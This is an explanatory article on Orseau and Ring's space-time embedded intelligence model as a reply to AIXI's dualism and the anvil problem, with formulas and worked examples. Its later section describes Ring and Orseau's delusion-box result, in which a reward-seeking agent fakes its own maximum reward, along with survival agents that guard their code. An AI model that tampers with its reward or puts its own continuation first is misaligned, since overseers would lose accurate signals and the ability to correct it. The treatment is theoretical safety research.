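# Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence as a reply to AIXI's dualism

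## Why is AIXI called a dualist agent, and what is the anvil problem?

Space-time embedded intelligence is a formal definition of machine intelligence for agents that the surrounding world computes and can modify. Orseau and Ring proposed it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) as a more realistic alternative to definitions that place the agent outside its world. The best-known agent defined in that older way is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as an upper bound on what any machine could do, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

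Critics object that AIXI cannot represent damage to its own computation, and they usually illustrate this with a robot that drops an anvil on its own head. How far the objection holds depends on details of AIXI's definition.

### The loop, the prior and the choice rule

Hutter starts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In each cycle $k$, the agent sends the environment an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then sends back a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. The agent and environment exchange nothing else. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

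The agent does not know which environment it faces, so AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each such program takes actions as input and outputs percepts. Infinitely many programs fit any finite record, so AIXI needs starting weights. Hutter takes them from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, a probability distribution that favours simple programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. When a percept contradicts a program, AIXI discards the program.

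Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With $e_i$ as shorthand for the percept of cycle $i$ (the observation $o_i$ together with the reward $r_i$), it comes to this:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\, \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

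The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The letter $q$ stands for a program, $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits, and $U$ for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The square brackets hold the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to cycle $m$, when the agent's life ends. Further left, each $\sum$ averages over the possible next percepts, and each $\max$ picks the best action for its cycle. The two alternate because the agent sees one percept before choosing again. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest score.

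Suppose one cycle remains and two programs still fit the record, one 3 bits long (weight 1/8) and one 5 bits long (weight 1/32). Pressing the left button gives a reward of 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. Pressing the right button gives 0.5 under the shorter and 0 under the longer. The weighted reward is 1/32 for left and 1/16 for right, so AIXI presses right.

The same ingredients give a score for any agent whatever. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of a policy $\pi$, the rule by which an agent chooses, as

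$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. AIXI gets the highest possible score; Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations.

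### An agent outside its world

AIXI has the same structure as Descartes's dualism, in which mind and body are different substances that act on each other. Laurent Orseau explained the comparison in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. He calls the framework dualist because the process that chooses the actions lies outside the environment, whereas any program on a real computer is part of the world and the world computes it.

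In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, describe the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist and say that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They repeat the common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. In both formulas above, the environment receives actions and returns percepts but has no access to the policy $\pi$.

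AIXI also considers only computable environments (strictly, environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), and AIXI itself does not belong to that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has the same gap because it considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and it is itself longer than that limit. This problem is separate from the dualism, which unlimited computing power would not remove, since AIXI would still choose its actions outside the environment and interact with it only through the action and percept channels.

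### The anvil

LessWrong's *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, credits the image to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He used it in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he wrote before LessWrong existed. AIXI and AIXItl, he wrote, will at some point drop an anvil on their heads "just to see what happens", since they cannot conceive that an outside event "could change the computational structure of their own operations". In terms of the formula, the argument goes like this:

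1. Every hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and puts out percepts.
2. Such a program can make the camera go dark or the arm go limp. It cannot touch the maximising and averaging by which AIXI chooses. Whatever happens in cycle $k$, the formula still takes a maximum in cycle $k+1$, and so on up to $m$.
3. AIXI therefore gives no probability to futures in which an event stops that calculation or makes it come out differently.
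4. When AIXI scores the action "drop the anvil", it counts rewards from cycles in which the smashed machine will in fact choose nothing. If the surviving programs predict enough reward there, dropping the anvil wins.

This argument supports only "might", which is weaker than Yudkowsky's "will". AIXI explores only when the weighted programs predict more reward from an untested action than from the alternatives, and that prediction depends on the machine's history.

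Rob Bensinger (2014) developed the objection at length in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for him and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Rob's first example is about memory rather than death. If someone points a sensor at AIXI's own memory chips, AIXI will learn to predict the sensor's readings, but it will still calculate its future actions as if it were going to choose them with its present memories intact.

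Xia suggests adding programs that halt, or that print a special "DEATH" symbol. Rob replies that a program that reproduces the whole record and then halts is more complex than one that carries on, because it needs an extra instruction. If that instruction adds 20 bits, halting starts out about a million times less probable, and the record can't change those odds, because both programs predict the same percepts up to the accident. Xia points out that the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 plausibly continues 2, 0, 0, 0. Rob grants this, but the memories of a robot at a cliff edge are unlikely to follow such a clear pattern toward zero.

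The argument works against an unexplained stop but is much less convincing against a blackout with a cause. One commenter under Bensinger's post noted that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that model the entire universe, which can represent a world without the agent in it. A program that simulates physics and takes its percepts from a simulated camera needs no extra rule for what follows the anvil, because the camera breaks in the simulation and the pixels go black.

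### Replies that keep AIXI

Orseau set out to replace the dualist framework, but he partly defends it. He treats the robot's body, including its sensors and effectors, as part of the environment and leaves only the brain outside. AIXI can then predict that a falling anvil will destroy the body, after which it will receive no information or reward and its actions will have no effect. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an unbroken run of zeros is the worst possible future, so AIXI will avoid it.

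Orseau told MIRI that this is safe only as long as we treat the skull and brain as unbreakable, ageless, and immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic waves. An anvil landing on the head would violate that assumption, but this matters less than it might seem, because a blow that crushes the processor will usually crush the camera and motors too. AIXI therefore avoids the anvil, even though it gets the mechanism wrong. The trouble comes from a blow that damages the processor but leaves the camera and motors intact.

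Bensinger posted comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers, one of whom addressed whether AIXI would learn to fear the anvil in time. The researcher answered that any learner, human or not, may not know about a danger it has never tried. On this view, the ignorance has nothing to do with a missing self-model. *Universal Intelligence* describes such a case. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in each of the first 12 rounds, so any sensible player says yes in the 13th, when the questioner shoots players who do. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive by luck, but Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, given what players knew at that point.

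Bensinger responds that people do not have to die to learn about death. They watch others die and infer that they can die too, because they belong to the same class. AIXI cannot put itself in such a class, so even the destruction of an identical twin would be just another input to it.

A commenter proposed a harder case for Bensinger, in which a single AIXI runs on several machines in different cities that share their data. If one machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. AIXI can learn that such losses reduce its reward without a concept of self, because it only needs to find a regularity between events and percepts, which is what it does best. Bensinger conceded that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one, but neither side proved what AIXI would learn.

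Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, thinks pain can teach an approximation of AIXI to protect its body. Its designers have to specify where its rewards come from, so they can wire the body's sensors to lower the reward when damage threatens. AIXI would then learn to avoid pain long before any fatal accident, without being told what its body is. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia makes a similar proposal with human trainers in place of sensors, but Rob has several worries. The trainers would teach AIXI to avoid what they consider deadly, and they may be wrong. AIXI might notice that punishment only comes when someone's hand is near the button. And small, passing punishments do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, so a good Bayesian agent might jump to find out.

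Built-in sensors solve the problem of a person controlling the reward button, and they probably help with the trainers' blind spots. They do not solve the problem of large amounts of reward, or protect against dangers that give no warning. A mountain-rescue robot has to work at the cliff edge, where one wrong step would destroy it before it could learn from the mistake. Memory can also be corrupted without causing pain.

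Wyeth admits that interference with the processor is a problem for standard AIXI. If electrodes forced the machine into bad moves, AIXI would record those moves in its history but learn nothing from them about the rules of its environment. He proposes a variant that recalculates, at every step, which actions it would have chosen in the past. If the machine can also observe what it actually did, it can learn the pattern of mismatches, and gentle tampering during training could teach it that a heavy blow would permanently corrupt its actions. He proved that this variant handles computable corruption of its actions as well as ordinary AIXI handles an environment with the corruption built in. The proof assumes that the machine always computes its intended action correctly and that the corruption happens afterwards.

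Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, took a different route and found a place for death in AIXI's existing mathematics. Some programs fall silent and never print another percept, and because of the halting problem no procedure can weed them all out. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, the shortfall is

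$$L_\nu(h, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h, a_t)$$

where $e_t$ ranges over the possible percepts. Martin and colleagues read $L$ as the probability that the agent dies at time $t$: no percept arrives, so no further action follows. They proved that a reward maximiser values every policy exactly as it would if the missing probability led to a permanent state with reward 0. An agent that knows its environment and gets rewards between 0 and 1 will thus avoid certain death. Shift the same rewards below zero and it will seek death, because 0 is now the best result on offer.

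So it is false that AIXI cannot represent an end to its percepts, at least in this version. (Hutter's one-line formula is less accommodating. It counts only programs that keep printing up to cycle $m$, while Martin and colleagues add up the reward cycle by cycle.)

Martin and colleagues proved that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes, however large the true risk. Each cycle it survives is evidence that it is safe, and it cannot update on its own death, which is the only evidence that could count the other way. For example, AIXI might be comparing an environment that kills it with probability 1% in every cycle with a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the deadly environment against the safe one by 0.99. After 100 cycles the odds are 37%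 of their starting value, and after 1,000 they are about 0.004%.

Actions AIXI has never taken are an exception. If it never jumps off a cliff, it collects no evidence about jumping and can continue to rate it as deadly. AIXI may therefore avoid cliffs and anvils. But its estimate of the danger comes from programs that stop producing output and has no particular connection to the state of its hardware, and a long series of narrow escapes lowers that estimate.

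### Damage short of death

These defences mostly treat the agent's reasoning as either intact or gone. But a real machine can also lose part of its memory, run altered code, or have a faulty processor while its camera and motors still work. The anonymous specialist answered part of this by arguing that a world in which one action has the effect of another after cycle 718 is just another computable environment, which AIXI can learn. That answer covers tampering with the output but not a change to the rule that produces the output, since every later $\max$ in the formula refers to the same rule, applied to the full and accurate history.

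In the 2013 interview, Orseau said that if any one of the assumptions protecting the brain is dropped, the agent may come to compute differently from the way it assumed, and so choose differently. A robot may suffer amnesia after a collision, and source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain. He added that when the environment can write to the agent's memory, the agent will generally have difficulty noticing. Bensinger treats such cases as part of naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that contains and computes it. Orseau and Ring responded by giving up the protected brain and letting the environment compute the agent's bits along with everything else.

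## How does the model put the agent inside its environment?

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring start with an agent separate from its environment and remove the separation in stages. They limit the agent's computing power, then move its code and memory into the environment, and finally let the environment run the code. They compare the usual framework to dualism and warn that an agent "may tend toward highly risky behaviors" if it does not recognise that something could alter its computer or its memory.

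### The best program for a given machine

A machine that followed AIXI's definition would calculate forever and never act. Orseau and Ring therefore begin with bounded optimality, a standard for agents that run on limited hardware. Russell and Subramanian explained the idea with tournament chess in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program could find the perfect move by searching every line of play to the end, but it would run out of time and lose long before it finished. They propose comparing whole programs instead of moves. A PC with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions, and any such program is bounded-optimal for that PC.

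In Orseau and Ring's notation, the definition is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_{q \in Q} p(q)\, V(\pi, q)$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of policies that the machine $M$ can run, $Q$ is the set of environments the agent might face, $p(q)$ is the probability of each one, and $V(\pi, q)$ is the utility of what happens when $\pi$ runs in $q$.

Suppose a mail-sorting machine can read addresses by three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn on average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points per letter. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the 5-second method, because the 7-second method never finishes.

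Russell and Subramanian put the utility function outside the agent. It describes the problem the designer wants to solve, and the optimal program need not represent it. Orseau and Ring also keep the utility function outside the agent throughout.

### A program that writes its successor

Bounded optimality leaves the choice of environments to whoever applies it. The Legg-Hutter measure covers every computable environment but does not account for the agent's resources. Orseau and Ring combine the two approaches and allow the agent to rewrite itself.

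The agent is a program with $\tilde{t}$ computation steps per cycle and $\tilde{l}$ bits to hold its source code and working memory. In each cycle, the machine runs the current policy $\pi_t$ on the latest observation. The policy outputs an action $a_t$ and the complete policy for the next cycle, $\pi_{t+1}$. If the policy runs out of time or space, the machine uses default values instead.

The policy has no other store of its past, so $\pi_{t+1}$ has to contain anything the agent is to remember. For example, $\pi_{t+1}$ could be a copy of $\pi_t$ with the last observation written somewhere inside it. Learning a fact and rewriting the code are then the same kind of operation. The value of a policy is

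$$V(\pi_t, ao_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid ao_{<t}\, a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(ao_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, ao_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $ao_{<t}$ is the record of actions and observations before cycle $t$. Policies may act at random, so $\pi_t(\ldots)$ is the probability that the policy outputs that action and that successor. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of the next observation. The utility function $u$ replaces AIXI's reward and scores the record between 0 and 1, and the discount $\gamma_t$ weights cycle $t$. The discounts add up to 1, which keeps the total finite. $V$ appears on both sides because a policy's value includes both the utility from the current cycle and the value of its successor. The optimal agent is the starting policy $\pi_1$ with the highest value.

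AIXI's formula has a $\max$ in every cycle, but here the only maximisation is over $\pi_1$. This makes no difference for a dualist agent with unlimited computing power, because the best policy is the one that takes the maximum every time. It matters when a later policy can be worse than the best one, because $V$ then depends on what $\pi_{t+1}$ would actually do.

This agent is still a dualist one, because the environment has no access to its policy.

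### Code and memory enter the world

Orseau and Ring had already tried giving the environment access to one part of the agent at a time. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) put the agent's code in the environment, which could read and rewrite it, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still ran it. One example is a survival agent, which gets 1 for each step in which its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. Once it considers action 0 likely enough to delete its program for a step, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

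In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper to the 2012 model, Orseau and Ring protect the agent's code from the environment and expose only its memory. One result gives a reason to allow random policies. They construct an environment that keeps returning the agent to the same memory state and gives a reward only if the agent acts differently than it did the first time. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it never gets the reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets the reward about half the time.

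The 2012 model exposes the agent's code and memory together to the environment, and Orseau and Ring call this a space-embedded agent. In each step, the outside computer runs $\pi_t$, which produces a candidate successor $\pi'_t$. The environment receives the candidate and returns the actual successor, $\pi_{t+1}$. The two may be identical, or the environment may have flipped a few bits, installed an engineer's update or overwritten all the code and memory with noise.

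Separate channels for actions and observations are now unnecessary. A camera image can arrive as a change to some of the bits in $\pi_{t+1}$, and a motor command can be a pattern in $\pi'_t$ to which the environment responds. Orseau and Ring therefore remove $a$ and $o$ from the equation:

$$V(\pi_t, \pi\pi'_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, \pi\pi'_{1:t})\big]$$

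The symbol $\pi\pi'$ stands for the record of actual policies and candidates. The sum over $\pi'_t$ covers what the agent's program might output, and the sum over $\pi_{t+1}$ covers what the world might do with that output.

A space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own code, such as an update in which its engineers add new sensors. AIXI and AIXItl cannot, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. However, a special protocol could let outsiders submit new code to the Gödel machine along with a proof.

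An environment that can read the agent's code can also give the agent lower rewards because of that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. A dualist environment can't do this because it receives only the agent's actions, so it can't distinguish between two programs that choose the same actions.

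### The world runs the code

The space-embedded agent still relies on a computer outside the world. Its program can take any amount of time, or even be uncomputable like AIXI, and the result still arrives before the environment's next step. A real agent is limited to the computing power available in its world.

In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment computes the agent. The processes that make up the world also carry out the agent's computation, as the physics of a laptop carries out the laptop's calculations. This is a stronger condition than running both on one machine, because a single computer could run the agent and a simulated world as separate programs, with the agent's program in protected memory that nothing in the simulation could reach.

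This changes one factor in the equation, $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, which was the probability that the outside computer would output $\pi'_t$ when it ran $\pi_t$. Orseau and Ring replace it with the probability that the environment turns $\pi_t$ into $\pi'_t$. The environment now carries out both halves of a step, and the candidate is just a state that the block passes through. Orseau and Ring merge the halves into one transition and again write its probability as $\rho$.

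The time limit $\tilde{t}$ disappears too, because the environment now determines how much the agent computes. The agent's actions can improve the hardware it runs on, an effect AIXI can neither predict nor control.

This gives the definition of the optimal space-time-embedded agent:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

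The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi_1$ is the initial content of the agent's memory block. It includes every bit, whether the bit works as code, as data or as nothing in particular.
- $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents, and $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ is the set of those with at most $\tilde{l}$ bits.
- $\pi_{1:t-1}$ is the sequence of contents from step 1 to step $t-1$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with step $t$ added.
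- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})$ is the probability that the content at step $t$ will be $\pi_t$, given everything the block contained before. Whoever applies the model has to supply these probabilities.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility at step $t$, a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the whole sequence so far.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$.
- $V(\pi_{1:t-1})$ is the expected total of the weighted utilities from step $t$ onwards.
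- $\pi^*$ is the initial content with the highest expected total.

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, replaces the recursion with the expected value of the sum $\sum_t \gamma_t u$. Suppose, for example, that only steps 2 and 3 count, with a weight of ½ each, and that the designers have two candidate programs. The cautious program has a 90% chance of surviving each step and earns a utility of 0.6 in each step it survives. The bold program has a 50% chance of surviving each step and earns 1. A destroyed program earns 0 from then on. The cautious program is worth ½ × 0.9 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.51, and the bold one is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25, or about 0.38, so the designers should write the cautious one.

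The survival chances in this example come from $\rho$, which covers both the dangers of the world and the program's own efforts to avoid them, without separating the two. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the agent as merged with its observations, because the environment delivers a new agent at every step, and also with its actions, leaving only a sequence of agents $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ and so on.

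### A problem for the designers

The definition does not require the agent to compute $V$, or to contain $u$, $\gamma$ or $\rho$ in any form. The best initial bits might be a planner, a learning algorithm or a table of fixed responses, depending on which has the highest value in the world that $\rho$ describes.

Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that fix $\pi_1$ before the interaction begins, such as the programmers, make a genuine choice. Everything afterwards is the environment's computation on those bits. They regard the equation as an exact statement of the goal of people trying to build a general AI. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau described this goal as finding the best initial setting of the bits in a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic environment. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares,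 2014) likewise treats $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ as the set of policies that the AI's first machine can run.

The model limits the length of the agent's program only at the start. Orseau and Ring say that the best initial policy might be infinitely long when nothing is yet known about the environment. A longer program can prepare for more possible worlds. The limit $\tilde{l}$ is the number of bits the programmers are willing to use. Hibbard notes that a finite environment would make this limit unnecessary. From the second step on, the environment determines the program's length, so the agent may grow onto other machines or lose most of its memory.

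The later $\pi_t$ need not be the agent. Once the interaction starts, the boundary between the initial bits and their surroundings may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating the later $\pi_t$ as a description of whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. The utility function $u$ can use only what $\rho$ outputs, but the designers can choose a $\rho$ whose later outputs describe the entire environment, while $\pi_1$ stays within $\tilde{l}$ bits. They can then score the agent by its effects on the world, including effects far from the computer where it started.

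### A tape and a grid

Orseau and Ring describe such a world in two ways. One is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which belongs to the agent. The machine that computes the environment uses this tape like any other working memory. The tape is part of the environment's internal state, with no outside computer or special interface. More agents can easily be added.

The other illustration is mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. In each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of $\tilde{l}$ cells. The designers choose the pattern inside the square, while the surrounding cells, possibly unlimited in number, may start in any state. The rules are deterministic, so the uncertainty in $\rho$ comes from the initial states of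 the surrounding cells.

Orseau and Ring give this agent a "heart", a pattern in some critical part of the square. The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter the square and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the largest expected discounted number of steps. If the square is large enough, the best pattern may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways, although none of its cells need represent the goal of survival. The heart can also drift away from its original cells. With a different utility function, the designers could instead aim for as many live cells as possible on the whole grid.

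### Who the agent is and when it dies

Reinforcement learning assumes the agent's existence and boundary. Orseau and Ring observe that their model leaves both open, and they ask which part of the whole computation gives an agent its identity. They mention the initial program, the utility function and the discounts as candidates. They also ask where the agent ends and the environment begins, and what it means for an agent to live or die. They do not answer these questions, but they consider it an advantage that the questions can be stated in their model.

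Some critics told Orseau that the framework is too general because a block of bits need not have inputs and outputs, which they consider essential to an agent. He replied in the MIRI interview that the framework does include stones, which ignore their inputs and output a constant. He also asked how anyone could identify an AI as a single entity after it had copied itself and split into parts across many machines.

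Later work recovers the familiar kind of agent as a special case. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents inside worlds like the Game of Life, where only nearby cells can affect a given cell in one step. They ask which outside cells help determine the agent's internal state some number of steps later. They prove that if those cells are exactly the agent's input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy that receives observations from a partially observable environment. This gives a precise condition for a boundary but does not distinguish perception from injury. In the Game of Life, every cell that touches the agent can affect it, so all of them would have to count as inputs, and a glider crashing into the agent would be an observation even if it destroyed the agent.

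Leuenberger applies the model to identity. To study cases such as teleportation and mind-uploading, he treats $\pi_t$ as the complete state of a mind and calculates how much weight a mind in state $a$ should give to the utility of a mind in state $b$. Using a universal prior and particular discounts, he finds that the weight is roughly proportional to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. Identity is then a matter of degree, since a near-perfect copy gets almost full weight and the weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe the difference. The result depends on his choice of prior and discounts, which Orseau and Ring's definition does not require.

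Death depends on the utility function in a similar way. The 2011 survival agent loses its utility if a single bit of its code changes, even if the change is an improvement. The Game of Life agent can lose or rebuild everything except its heart. If the heart breaks while the other cells continue computing intelligently, the utility falls to 0, but the equation does not determine whether the agent has died.

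The programmers are also part of the environment, so the first bits of the agent are a product of the world's initial conditions. Orseau and Ring point out that one can therefore ask which environments would most probably have generated a given intelligent agent, whereas the traditional framework assumes that the agent exists from the first step.

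## Does the model answer the anvil problem, and what are its limits?

In Orseau and Ring's final equation, a falling anvil is one of many events that can change the bits in the agent's memory block. The distribution $\rho$ assigns each change a probability, and a program loses value if the change ruins it. AIXI's formula has no term for such an event, so the model fills the gap that critics found in AIXI. But the designers need to know how likely anvils are before they can use the equation, and it does not show how a program inside the world could find out.

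### Agents that the world can rewrite

The anvil problem is about an agent that protects itself too little, whereas Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper describes an agent that does nothing except protect itself. They start with a "delusion box", which changes the agent's observations before they arrive, using a program that the agent supplies with each action. The box represents any way a machine could fake its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

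Once a reward-seeking agent is confident enough that the box exists, it will set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent would then get without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time $P$ passes $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 2/3 if $\bar r$ is one half.

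Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code in the environment and consider a special case in which the code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0. The original program can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about the world, so it gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. The survival agent's utilities are the same, so the two agents behave identically.

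Ring and Orseau call this result a "statement" supported by "arguments", rather than a proven theorem. It covers an agent that already knows its environment, though they think it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. The result also depends on the agent having only two possible programs. If an accident flipped a few harmless bits, the reward-seeker could go on faking its rewards, while the survival agent would score 0.

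A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gets its utility from ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It gains nothing from the delusion box because it already knows what it would tell the box to show. It still protects its code, since it needs the code to choose good experiments, but intact code alone gives it no utility. Orseau later told MIRI that the 2011 version works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

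An agent may also be unable to tell that something has changed its memory. In the "Memory Issues" paper, Orseau and Ring prove that an agent can sometimes detect a change because the altered memory contains an action it would never have taken. But they also describe an environment whose changes the agent can't detect. The environment lets the agent act normally for, say, ten steps, then deletes the last five from its memory and changes the last remaining observation. The agent would still have chosen every action it remembers, so it finds nothing wrong, and the environment can repeat this forever.

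A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Orseau and Ring argue, again informally, that once a reward-seeking agent behaves predictably, an environment could still fool it by switching between two complete histories of the right length. Encryption helps only if the environment lets the agent write to its own memory. Hibbard suggests a small secure memory that holds keys for checking the rest. That would work against many forgeries, but it brings back the assumption Orseau and Ring wanted to drop, that the environment cannot touch some part of the agent.

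The result that a coin-tossing agent can outperform every deterministic one also depends on memory resets. With two actions, the random agent earns an average reward of 1/2, while deterministic agents earn 0. For $|A|$ actions, Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average as $1/|A|$, but their construction seems to give $1 - 1/|A|$, because every action except the repeated one earns the reward. The two formulas agree when there are two actions. In the space-time-embedded model, the world must also supply the coin's randomness, since it runs the agent's code.

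No strategy helps against an environment that gives one particular agent 0 and every other agent 1. How much this matters depends on the probability of meeting such an environment. The environment has to contain a description of that agent, so a prior that favours simple environments will give the environment very little weight if the agent is a long and intricate program.

### Two bits and an anvil

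Orseau and Ring do not work through a numerical case. This constructed example uses a block of two bits, a core and a guard. The utility is 1 at each step in which the core is intact and 0 otherwise. Destroying the core or erasing the guard is permanent. The $k$-th step after the start has weight $2^{-k}$, so the weights sum to 1. The designers can start the core with or without a guard.

In world A, anvils fall. At each step, an anvil destroys an unguarded core with probability 1/2. A guarded core is safe for that step, but with probability 1/4 the guard is gone by the next one. An unguarded core survives $k$ steps with probability $2^{-k}$, so its value is

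$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \cdot 2^{-k} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A guarded core is certain to earn the first step's weight of 1/2. Half of the total weight is then left, and the guard is still there with probability 3/4. Its value $G$ therefore satisfies

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\,G + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \text{so} \quad G = \tfrac{13}{15}$$

World B has no anvils. The guard is permanent there, but it destroys the core with probability 1/2 at each step. The guarded core is worth 1/3, by the same sum as before, and the unguarded core is worth 1.

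| Initial bits | World A (anvils) | World B (harmful guard) |
|---|---|---|
| Core with guard | 13/15 | 1/3 |
| Core without guard | 1/3 | 1 |

If the designers give world A probability $p$, the guard is the better choice when

$$\tfrac{13}{15}\,p + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p) > \tfrac{1}{3}\,p + (1-p)$$

which means $p > 5/9$.

This calculation includes the destruction of the core and the loss of the guard, and it doesn't depend on the agent surviving to choose well later. AIXI's formula can't account for the destruction of its own computation in this way. But under the equation, the guard is the better choice only for designers who already think anvils are fairly likely. Designers who put $p$ at 1/2 will leave the core bare, and if they are in world A, they get 1/3 instead of 13/15.

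One could also object that the model addresses a different question. Yudkowsky and Bensinger asked how a reasoner could come to believe that an anvil would end its reasoning. In the example, neither bit encodes a belief about anvils. The designers hold the relevant beliefs and do their reasoning before the agent exists. If the best program for a richer world contains a reasoner that understands that it can be destroyed, the equation selects that program but doesn't help the designers write it.

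### Where the probabilities come from

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$", the universe in which we live. Among other things, they would like to understand why our universe allows intelligent agents to last for long periods, which they attribute partly to our protective skulls.
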